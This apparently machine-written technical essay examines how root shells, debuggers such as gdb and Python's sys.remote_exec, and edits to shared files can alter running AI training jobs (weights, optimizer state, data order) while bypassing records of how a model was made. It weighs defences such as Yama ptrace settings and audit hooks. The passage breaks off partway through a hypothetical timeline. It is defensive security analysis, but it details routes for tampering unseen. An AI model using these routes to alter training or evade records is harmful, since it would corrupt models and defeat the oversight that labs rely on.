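# Tampering with running AI training jobs through root shells and debuggers

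## How a long training run works and why people log in to it

A training job is the set of processes, usually on many machines, that together train one machine-learning model. Training the largest language models takes weeks. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main training of Meta's Llama 3 took 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. The model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

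During those weeks the people who run the job often have a shell on its machines, a command line through which they can inspect what the job is doing. With enough privilege they can also change the program in memory, the files it reads, the numbers that control its learning, or the order of its training data. Some of these manual changes are repairs and some could be sabotage, but both are made in the same way. A shell with this much privilege may also break the separation between users of a shared cluster, and it may make the cluster's own record of how the model was produced worthless as evidence.

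### One training step

Training repeats a short cycle, called a step, many thousands of times. A step takes around 20 seconds on Meta's cluster of about 100,000 GPUs (Salpekar, Varma et al., *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026).

Each process first loads a batch of examples, which for a language model are stretches of text. The model makes its predictions, and the program computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong they were. The program then works backwards through the model to find the gradient, which describes, for each weight (a learned parameter), how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Finally, a part of the program called the optimizer moves each weight a little in the direction that should lower the loss.

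One GPU could never get through the data in time, so the job divides it. Each numbered process, or rank, usually drives one GPU, and each machine in the cluster, or node, usually hosts several ranks. In the simplest arrangement every rank holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. If there are D ranks with gradients g₁ to g_D, they exchange them and compute the average

ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_D) / D,

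and every rank then applies ḡ to its own copy. Because all copies receive the same update, they stay identical, as Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, explain for the software with which the Allen Institute for AI trains its models. Models too big for one GPU need a further division, in which each rank holds only some layers or pieces and averages with the ranks that hold the same piece.

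Because gradients are averaged across nodes, one bad gradient on one node enters the update on every node. Wan and colleagues describe this as a problem with faulty hardware, where averaging also hides the source of the error, but a deliberately altered gradient would spread the same way. By contrast, ranks in the simple arrangement never compare weights, so a weight that someone altered on one rank would stay altered on that rank alone. Many large systems, including the Allen Institute's, also divide the optimizer's work. Each rank updates its own slice of the high-precision weights and passes the result to the others, so an altered slice reaches every copy at the next step.

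The optimizer keeps its own state between steps. Adam and AdamW, two widely used optimizers, store two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and use them to calculate how far to move the weight. *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on saving training jobs, describes a run at step N by its weights M and optimizer state O, and each step updates both. Two runs with the same weights but different optimizer states will therefore develop different weights, even on the same data.

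### Checkpoints, and where each piece lives

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the run from which the job can resume after a crash. Tao and colleagues list the contents of a 1,863 GiB checkpoint for a model with 166.7 billion parameters. Nearly all of it is three arrays of 621 GiB each: the weights and the two running averages. The remaining 0.04 GiB or so holds the step counters, the position in the data, the state of the random-number generator, the configuration and the list of data files. Despite its small size, this part determines which examples the model is trained on next.

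Meta's system writes weights and optimizer state to remote storage every 100 steps, or about every half hour, and records the position in the data at every step in a small separate file. ByteDance also keeps recent checkpoints in the nodes' memory and on their disks, because fetching terabytes over the network slows a restart. When a job restarts from a checkpoint, it loses anything that existed only in the old processes but keeps any changes already made to the saved state or to the files that the new processes read.

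A training run is spread across several places. Ordinary process memory on each node holds the running program, its current settings and a queue of upcoming batches. Meta's system can also move optimizer state there to free GPU memory. GPU memory holds the gradients, a working copy of the weights and usually the optimizer state. In the Allen Institute's software, the working copy is a lower-precision version that the optimizer refreshes from the high-precision weights at every step. An edit to the working copy alone would therefore last only until the next refresh, though its effect on that step's gradients would remain. Each node's disk holds temporary files and perhaps local checkpoints. Shared storage, which all the nodes can read, typically holds the dataset, training code, configuration files and permanent checkpoints. A separate service, the scheduler, decides which job runs on which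 nodes and starts and stops its processes.

### Why engineers want a shell

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a training job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. Software handles most of these automatically, because a dead GPU or a lost network link usually produces a clear error. People log in when a failure doesn't produce a clear error.

A hang is the typical reason to log in. The ranks can't finish averaging until all of them have joined, so one stuck process stops the whole job while the others wait without logging anything. ByteDance counted 5,506 hangs in three months across 778,135 training jobs, and one of them took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. *Flight Recorder*, a post by the makers of PyTorch, the most common training framework, points out that the error message that finally appears is generic and that the diagnosis needs data from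 every rank. One practitioners' guide, *Diagnosing Hangings and Deadlocks in Multi-Node Multi-GPU Python Programs*, recommends attaching a small tool, py-spy, to each process to find the line of code where it is stuck. The tool only reads from the process, but using it by hand requires a login on the node and permission to look inside a live training process.

Slow nodes are also hard to identify, because every rank waits for the slowest one and so all the machines look equally slow. Meta's engineers look for the GPU that spends the least time in the exchange, since it is the last to join.

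People also log in when the loss suddenly jumps or turns into "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation. On a Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, numerical faults caused 37 interruptions. The engineers traced them to seven machines, and finding the cause took from several hours to several days. In one case, a faulty machine made 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, abruptly jump by more than ten million. An investigator who finds a strange block of numbers in a model therefore has to consider both a faulty machine and a person as possible causes.

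Engineers also intervene on purpose. Of the roughly 55,000 incidents at ByteDance over three months, 9,582 were manual restarts to change code or data. When the loss spikes, for instance, engineers may skip the batches that seem to have caused it or retune the settings. In ByteDance's tests on 16,384 GPUs, sending a job back through the scheduler after a code change took 768 seconds, or about 3,500 GPU-hours of idle time. Somebody with a shell might therefore prefer to fix a small problem while the job is running.

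It is debatable how much of this work still requires a shell. Meta's diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 hangs that engineers had deliberately caused in jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. ByteDance's system automatically collects py-spy output, cuts the restart time after a code change to 65 seconds, and stores every code change in a database. With tools like these, a lab could probably withdraw routine shell access for hangs and slow nodes. Diagnosing numerical faults looks hardest to automate, since they often still needed manual investigation at Meta.

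### How they get one, and what it allows

The most familiar route is SSH, the standard program for remote login. The cloud company CoreWeave rents out clusters that run under Slurm, a widely used scheduler. According to CoreWeave's *pam_slurm_adopt* guide, the compute nodes accept SSH by default in current versions, and until an administrator restricts this, any user with a registered key can log in to any of them and start work outside the scheduler's control. Administrators usually restrict access with a login module from Slurm's developers. According to SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt* page, the module rejects users who have no job on the node, but a job's owner can still log in. It ties each session to the user's job, so the session ends when the job does.

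Schedulers also provide a way to log in to a running job. *How can I attach to a running Slurm job*, from the computing centre of the German university FAU, shows how to add an interactive step to the job, which opens a shell on its first node.

On many clusters the training processes run inside containers. A container is a group of processes that the operating system gives its own file system and process list, so that one job's software doesn't conflict with another's. Kubernetes, the most common system for managing containers, has an exec command that opens a shell inside a running one. Kubernetes' *Get a Shell to a Running Container* uses a web server as its example. The user opens a shell, lists the processes, installs some tools and writes a new front page, which the server delivers at the next request. This doesn't require restarting the server or changing the file that describes how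 to launch it. People can change a running training job in the same way, though the stakes are much higher.

What a user can do in a shell depends on the account. The root account can do anything on a Linux system, but root inside a container can be more limited. It may be able to install packages and rewrite the container's files without being able to see neighbouring containers. Root on the node can see all the containers there, because they share one operating-system kernel. Even an ordinary account can do a lot to its own job, including attaching a debugger if the system's rules allow it to use ptrace, the Linux call with which one process inspects and controls another.

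### Training as a build

Conventional software has faced this kind of tampering for longer. Programmers write source code, and a build turns it into the program that people install. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders got into the build system and added malicious code each time it ran, so a review of the source code would not have found it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, is an industry specification for making such tampering harder and for recording how software was built. Its terms fit training clusters fairly well.

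SLSA defines a build as a process that converts input sources and dependencies into output artifacts. The tenant is the user who defines the build's steps and supplies its external parameters, the top-level inputs with which it starts. SLSA calls tenants untrusted, meaning that the platform should not have to rely on their good behaviour. The control plane is the part of the platform that starts each build and produces its provenance, a signed statement of how the outputs were made, including the platform and external parameters used. Admins manage the control plane, and tenants must have no control over it. The steps run in the build environment, which for a distributed build includes every machine and container involved.

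Google (2023) argued on its security blog that training is a build, because it transforms input data into output data, and that the training data is one of its dependencies. This matters because nobody can tell by inspecting a finished model whether someone planted bad behaviour in it, so one has to know how it was made. In a training cluster, then, the researcher is the tenant, the cluster team are the admins, the GPUs and their nodes are the build environment, and the model is the output. A researcher with root on a node has some of the power that SLSA reserves for admins, and SLSA's rules for isolating builds from one another assume that tenants don't have it.

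The analogy between training and a software build is looser for long runs. Google's post suggested existing build services for training that needs no GPUs, and offered experimental tools for smaller models. A compiler usually finishes in minutes or hours with nobody logged in. Over ten days of training, restarts split one ByteDance job on 1,000 GPUs into 28 separate runs, some with new code. The whole job could count as one build, or each restart could count as a new build that takes the last checkpoint as a dependency. Under SLSA, the control plane initializes a single environment for each build, which seems to favour the second reading. Either way, a restart passes through the control plane, which can record it, whereas an edit made through a shell bypasses the control plane.

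A training record would also need to contain more than a typical software record. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose that it list the datasets, the code version, the software environment, the optimizer settings and random seeds, the hardware, and cryptographic fingerprints of the logs and the finished model. They note that developers rarely bind such claims to the model cryptographically. Most of the listed items are fixed at launch, so a later manual change could make the record inaccurate from that point on.

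A person with a shell can make that change in four places. These places overlap somewhat, because the optimizer's numbers and the data position are in memory while the job runs and also in a checkpoint file once the job has saved them.

| Place | What it contains | What a change affects |
|---|---|---|
| Process memory | The running program and its current settings | How the job computes its next steps |
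| Files | Code, configuration, data and checkpoints | Whatever the job reads next, in many cases only after a restart |
| Optimizer numbers | Running averages, step counters, the learning rate (which scales each update) | The size and direction of later weight updates |
| Data order | Position in the data, random seeds, queue of batches | Which examples the model learns from, and when |

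## Attaching a debugger to a training process

A debugger, usually gdb on Linux, can stop another program, examine its memory and alter that memory before letting the program continue. It can therefore change a running job's code and settings without modifying any file.

Researchers write most training code in Python, so the process on each rank is typically a Python interpreter, a C program that executes their code. The operating system controls who may attach to it. Even with permission, attaching used to be risky, because a debugger that interfered with the interpreter at the wrong moment could crash it and take the whole job down. Python 3.14, released in October 2025, removed most of that risk.

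### Who may attach

Debuggers on Linux use ptrace to attach to other processes. The Linux manual's *ptrace(2)* page lists the checks the kernel runs before allowing this. First, the caller's user and group IDs must match the target's, or the caller must hold CAP_SYS_PTRACE, the capability to trace other processes. Capabilities are parts of root's power that the kernel can grant separately. Next, the kernel checks the target's "dumpable" flag, which programs holding secrets can switch off. If the flag is off, the caller needs CAP_SYS_PTRACE. Finally, security modules can deny access. One module, which is always active, blocks callers without CAP_SYS_PTRACE from tracing a target that has capabilities they lack.

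A researcher's shell and training job normally run under the same account, so their IDs match. If a team launches all its jobs from one shared account, each member's IDs also match everyone else's jobs. A training program could switch off its own dumpable flag, as the SSH key agent does, but it would then stop producing core dumps, the memory snapshots that engineers use to investigate crashes. The tenant also writes the training program, so the tenant controls the flag.

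Many systems add a stricter rule through Yama, an optional security module. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* page explains that without it, an attacker who takes over one program, such as a chat client, can read passwords and keys from everything else the same user is running. Administrators choose one of four values for Yama's ptrace_scope setting.

| ptrace_scope | Who may attach |
|---|---|
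| 0 | Any process that passes the ordinary checks, including one with the same user ID |
| 1 (default) | A process that started the target, directly or through its children; a process that the target has named as its debugger; any holder of CAP_SYS_PTRACE |
| 2 | Only holders of CAP_SYS_PTRACE |
| 3 | Nobody, including root, until the machine reboots |

At setting 1, a researcher who logs in over SSH and points gdb at a running rank will normally fail to attach, because gdb didn't start that process. But the rule is meant to protect users from their own compromised programs, not to restrain the users themselves, and the target process can lift it with a single call that lets any otherwise permitted process attach. The tenant supplies the training code and can have it make that call at launch, so a platform that wants to keep tenants out of their own running jobs needs at least setting 2.

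Setting 2 disables gdb for every user without CAP_SYS_PTRACE. In May 2026, a flaw in the kernel's ptrace check let ordinary users read protected files, and *CVE-2026-46333 (ssh-keysign-pwn) Linux kernel vulnerability mitigations* (Canonical, 2026) recommended setting 2 for Ubuntu systems until they had the fix. A process with CAP_SYS_PTRACE can change the setting back to 0, so it doesn't stop root on the node from attaching a debugger. Setting 3 does, but root could still reboot the machine, which kills the ranks on it, or edit the job's files instead of its memory.

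### Attaching from inside and outside a container

A container usually has its own process list, called a PID namespace. A debugger selects its target by process number, and processes in neighbouring containers have no number on this list, so a shell in one container normally can't attach to a process in another. Administrators can relax this limit. In Kubernetes, for example, they can let several containers in one group share a process list, or give a container the node's list. The limit doesn't apply to root on the node.

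A shell opened in the training container with an exec command can see the training process and usually has the same account and capabilities. It therefore passes the ordinary permission checks, and whether it can attach a debugger depends on Yama. The Python documentation's *Remote debugging attachment protocol* tells users whose attempt fails to add the SYS_PTRACE capability to the container or to start it in privileged mode. The capability permits tracing, whereas privileged mode removes most of the restrictions that separate the container from the node. A cluster team that turns on privileged mode so that engineers can debug hangs gives them much more access than debugging requires.

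User namespaces are another exception. They give a group of processes its own set of accounts and capabilities, so a process can be root inside the namespace and an ordinary user outside it. According to the Linux manual, a process outside the namespace with the same user ID as its creator has every capability within it, including CAP_SYS_PTRACE. Settings 1 and 2 therefore do not protect processes inside the namespace from that user. Some research clusters let users start "rootless" containers this way to avoid giving them root. On such a cluster, a user could start a job in a rootless container, log in to the node under the same account, and attach to the job even at setting 2.

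### Writing through the memory file

Linux also presents each process's memory as a file, /proc/PID/mem, where PID is the process number. A user needs ptrace permission to open another process's file. Traditionally, writes to this file bypassed memory protections, so they could overwrite a program's machine code, which is normally read-only.

Ratiu's patch *proc* (2024), which Linux has since adopted, added a boot option that limits who can override memory protections through `/proc/<pid>/mem`. The value "always" keeps the traditional behaviour, "ptrace" lets only a currently attached debugger override the protections, and "never" lets nobody override them through this file. The patch kept "always" as the default because a stricter one could break gdb. Eighteen months later, Linus Torvalds's follow-up patch, also titled *proc*, made "ptrace" the default for newly configured kernels. The kernel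 test robot's report on *proc* (2026) shows the new default in the main kernel by late April 2026. Two of the kernel's own test programs failed under it because they write to read-only memory without attaching first. New kernels built from an old configuration file keep the old behaviour, so many clusters probably still have it.

The new default does little to protect a training job because it applies only to memory that the program itself isn't allowed to write to. Learning rates, batch queues and Python objects must be writable for the program to work, so anyone with ptrace permission can still overwrite them through the file.

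Kernel developers were still discussing the remaining gaps in August 2026. Christian Brauner pointed out that ptrace's write commands override memory protections even when the boot option is set to "never". Horn (2026), in *proc*, replied that debuggers need some ability to do this to set breakpoints, and that a system that can't allow it should probably block ptrace or restrict it to mostly reading. According to a further reply in the *proc* thread, systems with strict requirements would benefit from a finer control, along with an audited "debug" mode in which an administrator deliberately relaxes it. Large training clusters look like good candidates for such a mode, since their engineers rarely need a debugger but need it urgently when they do.

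### How gdb runs code in another process

A user with permission to attach can overwrite a number in memory directly, but the right number is hard to find. A Python program keeps its settings in many small objects that point to one another, at addresses that differ between runs. It is often easier to make the process execute extra code, which can look up a setting by name.

Galindo Salgado, Wozniski and Stojanovic (2024), in *PEP 768*, the design document for the interface added in Python 3.14, describe how gdb does this:

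1. It uses ptrace to obtain a small piece of executable memory inside the target.
2. It writes a short sequence of machine instructions there.
3. It saves the registers of one thread. These are the processor's working values, including the address of the next instruction.
4. It points the thread at the new instructions.
5. It lets the process run until the thread reaches a breakpoint at their end.
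6. It restores the saved registers, and the thread continues from where it was.

This method is risky because gdb stops the thread at an arbitrary moment, when the interpreter may be in the middle of an operation. If the thread was reserving memory and had only partly updated its list of free blocks, the process can crash when the injected code also tries to reserve memory. If the interpreter was clearing away unused objects, injected code that modifies objects can corrupt the interpreter's records. Injected code that accesses the state of the interpreter's threads at a bad time can also cause a deadlock, in which threads wait for one another forever.

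Tools that inject code this way, such as the debugger DebugPy and the memory profiler Memray, are designed to limit the danger, for instance by running the new code in a separate thread or picking a better moment. Galindo Salgado and colleagues argue that no such tool can be fully safe without support from the interpreter. Their argument about the mechanism is convincing, but they give no failure rates, so it is hard to tell how often an experienced user would crash a training process.

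Even a rare crash would matter in a large job, because a restart leaves all the GPUs idle and loses the work done since the last checkpoint. An engineer using gdb to fix a minor setting would risk causing a larger problem, and a saboteur would risk a conspicuous failure on a particular node. Both had a reason to prefer editing files and restarting the job.

Attaching a debugger can also disturb a program even if the debugger runs no code in it. According to the Linux manual, attaching can make certain system calls return early with an error, and programs that don't expect this may misbehave.

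### The interface in Python 3.14

The new interface leaves the timing to the interpreter. While executing Python code, the interpreter regularly checks a flag called eval_breaker for pending work, such as handling a signal from the operating system. At these points it holds no internal locks and its data structures are consistent, so it can safely run other code. Because this check already existed, the designers could add to it without slowing normal execution.

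To use the interface, a debugger first locates the interpreter's main data structure in the target's memory. A table at the start of that structure lists where the other parts are. The debugger then chooses a thread and makes three changes to that thread's record. It writes the path of a Python file into a reserved space of 512 bytes, sets a flag to 1 to mark a request as pending, and sets a bit in eval_breaker. When the thread next reaches a safe point, the interpreter detects the request, opens the file and runs it.

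Python wraps all this in one function, sys.remote_exec(pid, script), which takes the target's process number and the script's path. According to the Python documentation, the two interpreters must be the same version, since their memory layouts can otherwise differ. The call returns immediately and doesn't indicate when or whether the script ran. One of the main purposes of the design was to let pdb, Python's standard debugger, attach to a running program as gdb does.

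The script runs inside the target as ordinary Python. It can inspect the modules that the training program has loaded, print a variable, change a setting or replace a function. If the script fails with an ordinary Python error, the interpreter reports the error and continues running the training program. This makes it considerably safer than gdb for manual changes, although a script that sets a harmful value can still ruin the run.

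Just before running the script, the interpreter raises an audit event, which notifies any monitoring function, or hook, installed in the process. Galindo Salgado and colleagues call the event debugger_script in their sample code, and it includes the script's path. A hook can record the event and can also block the script by raising an error. If no hook is installed, the event has no effect.

There are three ways to disable the interface:

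- Setting the environment variable PYTHON_DISABLE_REMOTE_DEBUG, to any value at all, when launching the program.
- Starting Python with the option -X disable-remote-debug.
- Building Python with the option --without-remote-debug, which leaves out the feature altogether.

If tenants on a training platform bring their own containers and write their own launch commands, they control all three ways of turning the interface off, which then serve only as optional safeguards for the tenant. The platform can rely on them only if it supplies the Python installation or fixes the launch settings, and then verifies that the job is using that installation or those settings. None of the three removes ptrace permission, so a user who could attach before can still attach with gdb when the interface is off.

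A change made to a running job through a debugger lasts only until the job restarts, but the weights learned under the altered setting remain in the job's checkpoints.

### Whether the interface adds a security risk

Galindo Salgado and colleagues say that their interface introduces no new security concern. They argue mainly that a debugger must write to the target's memory to use it, and anyone who can do this could already take over the process by other means. The kernel applies the same ptrace checks as before, so Yama restricts the new interface just as it restricts gdb. They also chose to have the debugger write a file path instead of the code itself, so an attacker who could write to the interpreter's memory through a bug, but couldn't create files on the machine, would gain nothing from the interface.

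The Linux news site LWN reports that Galindo Salgado got the idea for the interface from process_vm_writev, an existing system call that lets one process write directly into another's memory. Linux already allowed such writes before the interface gave them a safe and documented use.

The claim therefore holds up well as a statement about permission, with one small exception that the PEP itself notes. The script sits in a file between the request and the next safe point. A person who can overwrite that file, or redirect a link in its path, can run their own code inside the target without any ptrace permission. This requires somebody else to be using the interface legitimately at the time, but it is plausible on a cluster where engineers keep their debugging scripts in a shared directory that the whole team can write to.

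Whether people tamper with a running job depends on how difficult and risky it is, as well as on whether they have permission. According to the PEP, attaching to a live Python program used to require deep knowledge of both the operating system and the interpreter, and could still crash the program. Now it takes one function call and a short script. The same people have permission to make live changes as before, but more of them are able to, and they have less reason to fear breaking the job. This probably matters most for well-meant changes. An engineer who would once have restarted the job, leaving a record with the scheduler, may now adjust it in place.

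Another risk is that administrators will loosen the permissions to make the feature work. The Python documentation shows how to set ptrace_scope to 0 until the next reboot, with a warning to do so only in trusted environments. This setting applies to the whole node, so changing it for one debugging session exposes every process there to other processes under the same account.

The new interface, sys.remote_exec, also helps defenders because it raises an audit event every time it is used, whereas injecting code with gdb doesn't automatically raise such an event. A lab that installed an audit hook in its training program and steered engineers towards sys.remote_exec would get better records of routine live changes. But it couldn't treat the absence of an event as evidence that nobody had made a change, because the same people could still use the older methods.

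### Tools that only read

Much of the debugging on a training cluster requires no changes. For example, py-spy can help diagnose a hang just by reading each rank's call stack, the list of functions the rank is in the middle of executing.

Python 3.15, released on 9 October 2026, includes a tool of this type in the standard distribution. *What's new in Python 3.15* lists among its highlights a new profiling package with a sampling profiler, code-named Tachyon, which reads a program's call stack many times a second to work out where the program spends its time. Bartosz Zaczyński explains in a Real Python tutorial that a user with the right permissions can attach Tachyon to a running process by its process ID, without restarting or modifying the process.

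Linux distinguishes between two levels of access to another process. The lower level covers minor details such as the process's status, while the higher one covers attaching a debugger and writing to memory. A profiler needs the higher level because, as Galindo Salgado and colleagues explain, the system calls for reading and for writing another process's memory are both subject to the checks that govern debuggers. The kernel does not hold a tool with this access to reading only, so a user who has permission to run a profiler on someone's job also has permission to alter the job.

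A platform that sets ptrace_scope to 3 to prevent live changes also disables its external profilers, which are the most convenient way to diagnose a hang. Administrators could use seccomp, a kernel feature that blocks individual system calls, to allow the read call and forbid the write call, but they would have to block the memory file and ptrace's own commands separately.

A more practical answer is to have a service read the process for engineers. The service holds the capability, runs one fixed profiler when an engineer requests it or when the job stalls, and returns the output. Engineers get the call stacks without permission to write to the process's memory, and the cluster team has one program to protect instead of many shells. ByteDance's automatic collection of py-spy output comes close to this design.

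The new interface also can't read the state of some hung processes. A script sent through sys.remote_exec runs in the main thread at its next safe point, and a hung rank may never reach one because its main thread is stuck inside a communication library, waiting for the other ranks. The PEP suggests following the request with a signal, which can wake a thread from some kinds of waiting but won't release every hang. An external reader doesn't need the target to run any code. So for the most common reason to log in, engineers have little need for an interface that writes to the process.

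### Pausing one rank of many

When gdb attaches to a process, it normally stops all of the process's threads. If the process is one rank of a distributed training job, every other rank has to wait for it at the next exchange of gradients. The stopped rank's GPU finishes the work already queued for it and then goes idle.

On a job with 16,384 GPUs where every rank waits for every other, pausing one process in a debugger for a minute wastes about 270 GPU-hours. If the engineer resumes the process soon enough, the job continues as before, and the pause appears in its timing records as one slow step.

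A longer pause ends the job, because training frameworks limit the time for each exchange so that a dead rank can't leave the others waiting indefinitely. In PyTorch the default limit is ten minutes for jobs on NVIDIA GPUs, and operators can change it. When the limit expires, the waiting ranks stop waiting and the job fails, after wasting roughly 2,700 GPU-hours at this scale. It then restarts from its last checkpoint, without the engineer's change.

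The pause can be much shorter with the Python 3.14 interface. The Python documentation strongly recommends suspending the target while the debugger reads and writes the target's internal structures, but this involves only a handful of memory operations. The rank is then delayed for as long as the script runs. If the script opens an interactive pdb session, the main thread waits while the engineer types, and the job stalls as it does under gdb.

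Changing a setting across the whole job is harder, because sys.remote_exec reaches one process at a time. With eight GPUs to a node, changing it on all 16,384 ranks means making the request on 2,048 machines, each of which must be able to read the script. The ranks won't all run the script at the same instant. Some may apply the new setting before a particular update and others after it, so copies of the model that should be identical could diverge. If the script changes which exchanges a rank takes part in, the job may hang.

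A competent engineer can avoid this by having the script schedule the change for a later step number, which every rank will reach in turn. A consistent live change to a large job therefore takes some planning and leaves traces on many nodes. Changing a single rank is much simpler and can still influence the whole model through the averaged gradients.

### Reaching GPU memory

An ordinary debugger such as gdb can access the host machine's memory but not the GPU's. The training program holds references to the weights, but gdb can't follow them because they point to addresses in GPU memory. gdb can access optimizer state only if the job has moved it to host memory.

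CUDA-GDB, NVIDIA's debugger for its GPUs, extends gdb to GPU code and is meant mainly for finding bugs during development. It can halt GPU threads, show what they are doing, and read or change values in GPU memory. Attaching it to a running program requires the same ptrace permission as gdb, so Yama's settings apply to it as well. Halting one rank's GPU also stalls the exchange of gradients, with the same consequences as stopping the host process.

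Altering the weights of a running job doesn't require such a specialised tool. A Python script running inside the training process can use the training framework, which has access to the GPU and can look up each array of weights by name. A few ordinary commands can read a layer's weights or overwrite them directly in GPU memory. Before Python 3.14, people could do this by injecting Python code with gdb, at the risk of a crash. Since that release, a user with ptrace permission on a node has had a documented and fairly dependable way to get from a shell to the weights on the node's GPUs.

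## Editing code, configuration and checkpoints on shared storage

A person who can't attach a debugger to a training job may still be able to change it by editing a file. This requires permission to write to a directory the job reads from, but no ptrace permission and sometimes no access to the job's nodes. The edit often doesn't take effect until a process next reads the file, because a running process uses the code it has already loaded into memory.

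Many such moments occur in a long run, some during normal operation. The most important is a restart, when every process starts over and rereads nearly everything.

### What a running job still reads

Python programs load code as modules, most of which are ordinary files. The Python documentation's *The import system* explains that when a program imports a module, the interpreter first checks a table of modules it has already loaded. If the module is there, the interpreter uses that copy without checking the disk. Otherwise it searches a list of locations, mostly directories, and runs the first match. Editing a module's file therefore affects a running job only if the job hasn't yet imported that module and does so later.

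Training programs often delay some imports. Code for evaluating the model or handling a rare error may load only when the job first needs it, perhaps days after launch. Until then, anyone who can write to the file can change that code, and anyone who can add a module of the same name to a directory earlier in the import search path can have that module load instead. An assessor has to check the permissions on every directory in the path.

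To save time, Python keeps a translated version of each module, called bytecode, in a cache file. By default, it compares the source file's size and modification time with stored values to decide whether the cache is current. It can instead compare a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the source file's contents. Both checks are meant to detect outdated caches, and neither confirms that the bytecode is a faithful translation of the source. The cache files therefore need the same write protection as the source, and reviewing the source alone doesn't establish what code Python ran.

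Data-loader workers, the helper processes that read and prepare batches for a rank, are another route. According to the PyTorch documentation's *torch.utils.data*, a job creates new workers each time it begins iterating over a dataset, unless it keeps the old ones alive. Many pretraining runs go through their data only once, so they start their main workers once per launch, but a periodic evaluation may start its own.

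Whether a new worker reads code from disk depends on how Python starts it. With the "fork" method, the worker starts as a copy of the training process and inherits its loaded modules. With "spawn", a fresh interpreter runs the main script again, so it picks up any edits made since launch. The Python documentation page *multiprocessing* describes a third method, "forkserver", in which workers are copies of a separate server process. They don't inherit the training process's modules and must import whatever the server hasn't loaded.

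Python 3.14 changed the default multiprocessing start method on Linux from fork to forkserver. This affected PyTorch's data-loader tests, and its developers responded by setting the method back to fork, according to *Torch.compile support for Python 3.14 completed*. A job's exposure therefore depends on its Python and PyTorch versions and on any start method its code selects.

The workers also read the training data. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that on the cluster that trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter language model, each node loaded about 200 GB of checkpoint and training data into memory during the first 25 minutes. Traffic from the shared storage then fell to almost nothing. An edit to a data file after that might not reach the job until the nodes detected the change and fetched the file again, or until the job restarted.

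Training programs usually read their configuration only at launch, but some check a control file at regular step intervals so that engineers can adjust a setting or request an extra checkpoint. Anyone who can write to that file can change a setting in the running job almost immediately. If the program logs each value it reads with the step number, the log will contain a record of the change.

Compiled kernels, the routines that run on the GPU, are less visible. Tools such as Triton and PyTorch's torch.compile can generate kernels as the job runs and save them in a cache directory, often in the user's home directory or a temporary one, so that later processes don't have to compile them again. These tools typically look up each kernel by a hash of its source code and compiler settings. Because the hash is computed from the compiler's input, it would still match if somebody altered the compiled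 output. A process normally reads the cache when it first needs a kernel, which can happen mid-run if the shape of the data changes. Jobs that share a cache directory share this risk, and SLSA forbids one build from planting entries in a cache that another build uses.

### Restart as a point of change

According to *SCOUT* (2026), the platform usually responds to a failure by rebuilding the whole distributed job and restoring every rank from the latest checkpoint known to be complete and clean. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps at ByteDance. Each node loads a container image of 25 to 40 GB and starts the container. It then installs packages missing from the image, runs health checks and launches the training program, which loads the checkpoint and sets up its data loaders.

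Restarting a job can change its code even when nobody has tampered with it. ByteDance leaves some packages out of the image and installs them at launch, because engineers update them often and rebuilding the image each time would be slow. Unless the job specifies exact package versions, a restart may install newer ones than the original launch did.

Li and colleagues addressed this by saving the installed packages. On a job's first run, their system compares the package directory on one node before and after installation, compresses every added or modified file, and uploads the archive to shared storage. When the job restarts, every node restores these files instead of reinstalling the packages. This keeps versions stable, but it also means that the whole job gets its code from one archive. The archive expires when a job parameter changes, such as a package version or the type of GPU. Changing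 a file inside the archive wouldn't trigger that rule, so the system would need to check the contents separately.

The type of restart determines which earlier edits survive. A full restart normally destroys the containers, along with any changes made to files inside them through a shell, but edits on shared storage persist. ByteDance also has a faster "hot update", which replaces the training code but leaves the containers in place, so an altered file inside a container could survive it.

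Wan and colleagues describe how ByteDance's system holds non-urgent code changes until the next failure forces a restart, or for 24 hours by default if none occurs. An unrecorded edit on shared storage reaches the job in much the same way, but the system records only the planned changes, which it can roll back. If an unrecorded edit made the restarted job crash, the rollback might restore the official code and leave the faulty file in place. Engineers could also waste time looking for a second broken machine, since Wan and colleagues report that code faults are hard to distinguish from hardware faults right after an update.

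A file edit is also easier to apply consistently than a live change through a debugger. When all ranks restart together and import the same shared file, they all load the new version before the first step. A system that restarted only the failed machines would mix old and new code.

### How soon a restart comes

Solar Open trained on 60 nodes with eight GPUs each. Lablup counted 23 abnormal terminations in 1,294 hours of training, or one every 56.2 hours. If terminations occur at random at a constant average rate, the probability of at least one within t hours of an edit is

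P = 1 − e^(−t/M),

where M is the average time between terminations. With M = 56.2, the job has about a 57 per cent chance of restarting within two days and a 95 per cent chance within a week. Real terminations were less regular than the formula assumes, and the longest session lasted 9.3 days.

Larger jobs restart much more often. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, so an edit to a shared file would almost certainly have taken effect within a day. Li and colleagues describe a job on 4,864 GPUs that restarted even more often, with 26 full startups, ten of them for debugging, and six hot updates in 21 hours.

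Many clusters limit how long a job may run, so some restarts are scheduled. The SCI Institute's *Automatic Job Requeuing (Checkpointing)* shows users how to work within the limit. Slurm signals the job shortly before time runs out, the program saves a checkpoint and exits, and the submission script requeues the job. Slurm keeps a copy of the submission script from when the user submitted it, but it doesn't copy the programs that the script launches, so edits to those programs take effect when the job restarts.

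A job can restart with the edited files when nobody is present. On the Solar Open cluster, the platform automatically retried failed jobs after a median of 11 minutes, including at night and on weekends. Whoever made the edit therefore doesn't need permission to restart the job or even to see it in the queue.

### Code that no commit contains

A hypothetical run with roughly Solar Open's failure rate shows how the record and the code come apart.

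- **Day 1.** The job launches from commit A, a saved version of the code in the team's repository. The platform records commit A. Every rank imports a library from a shared directory.
- **Day 10.** An engineer edits one function in that library, perhaps for a different experiment, and doesn't commit the change. The training job continues with the old function in memory.
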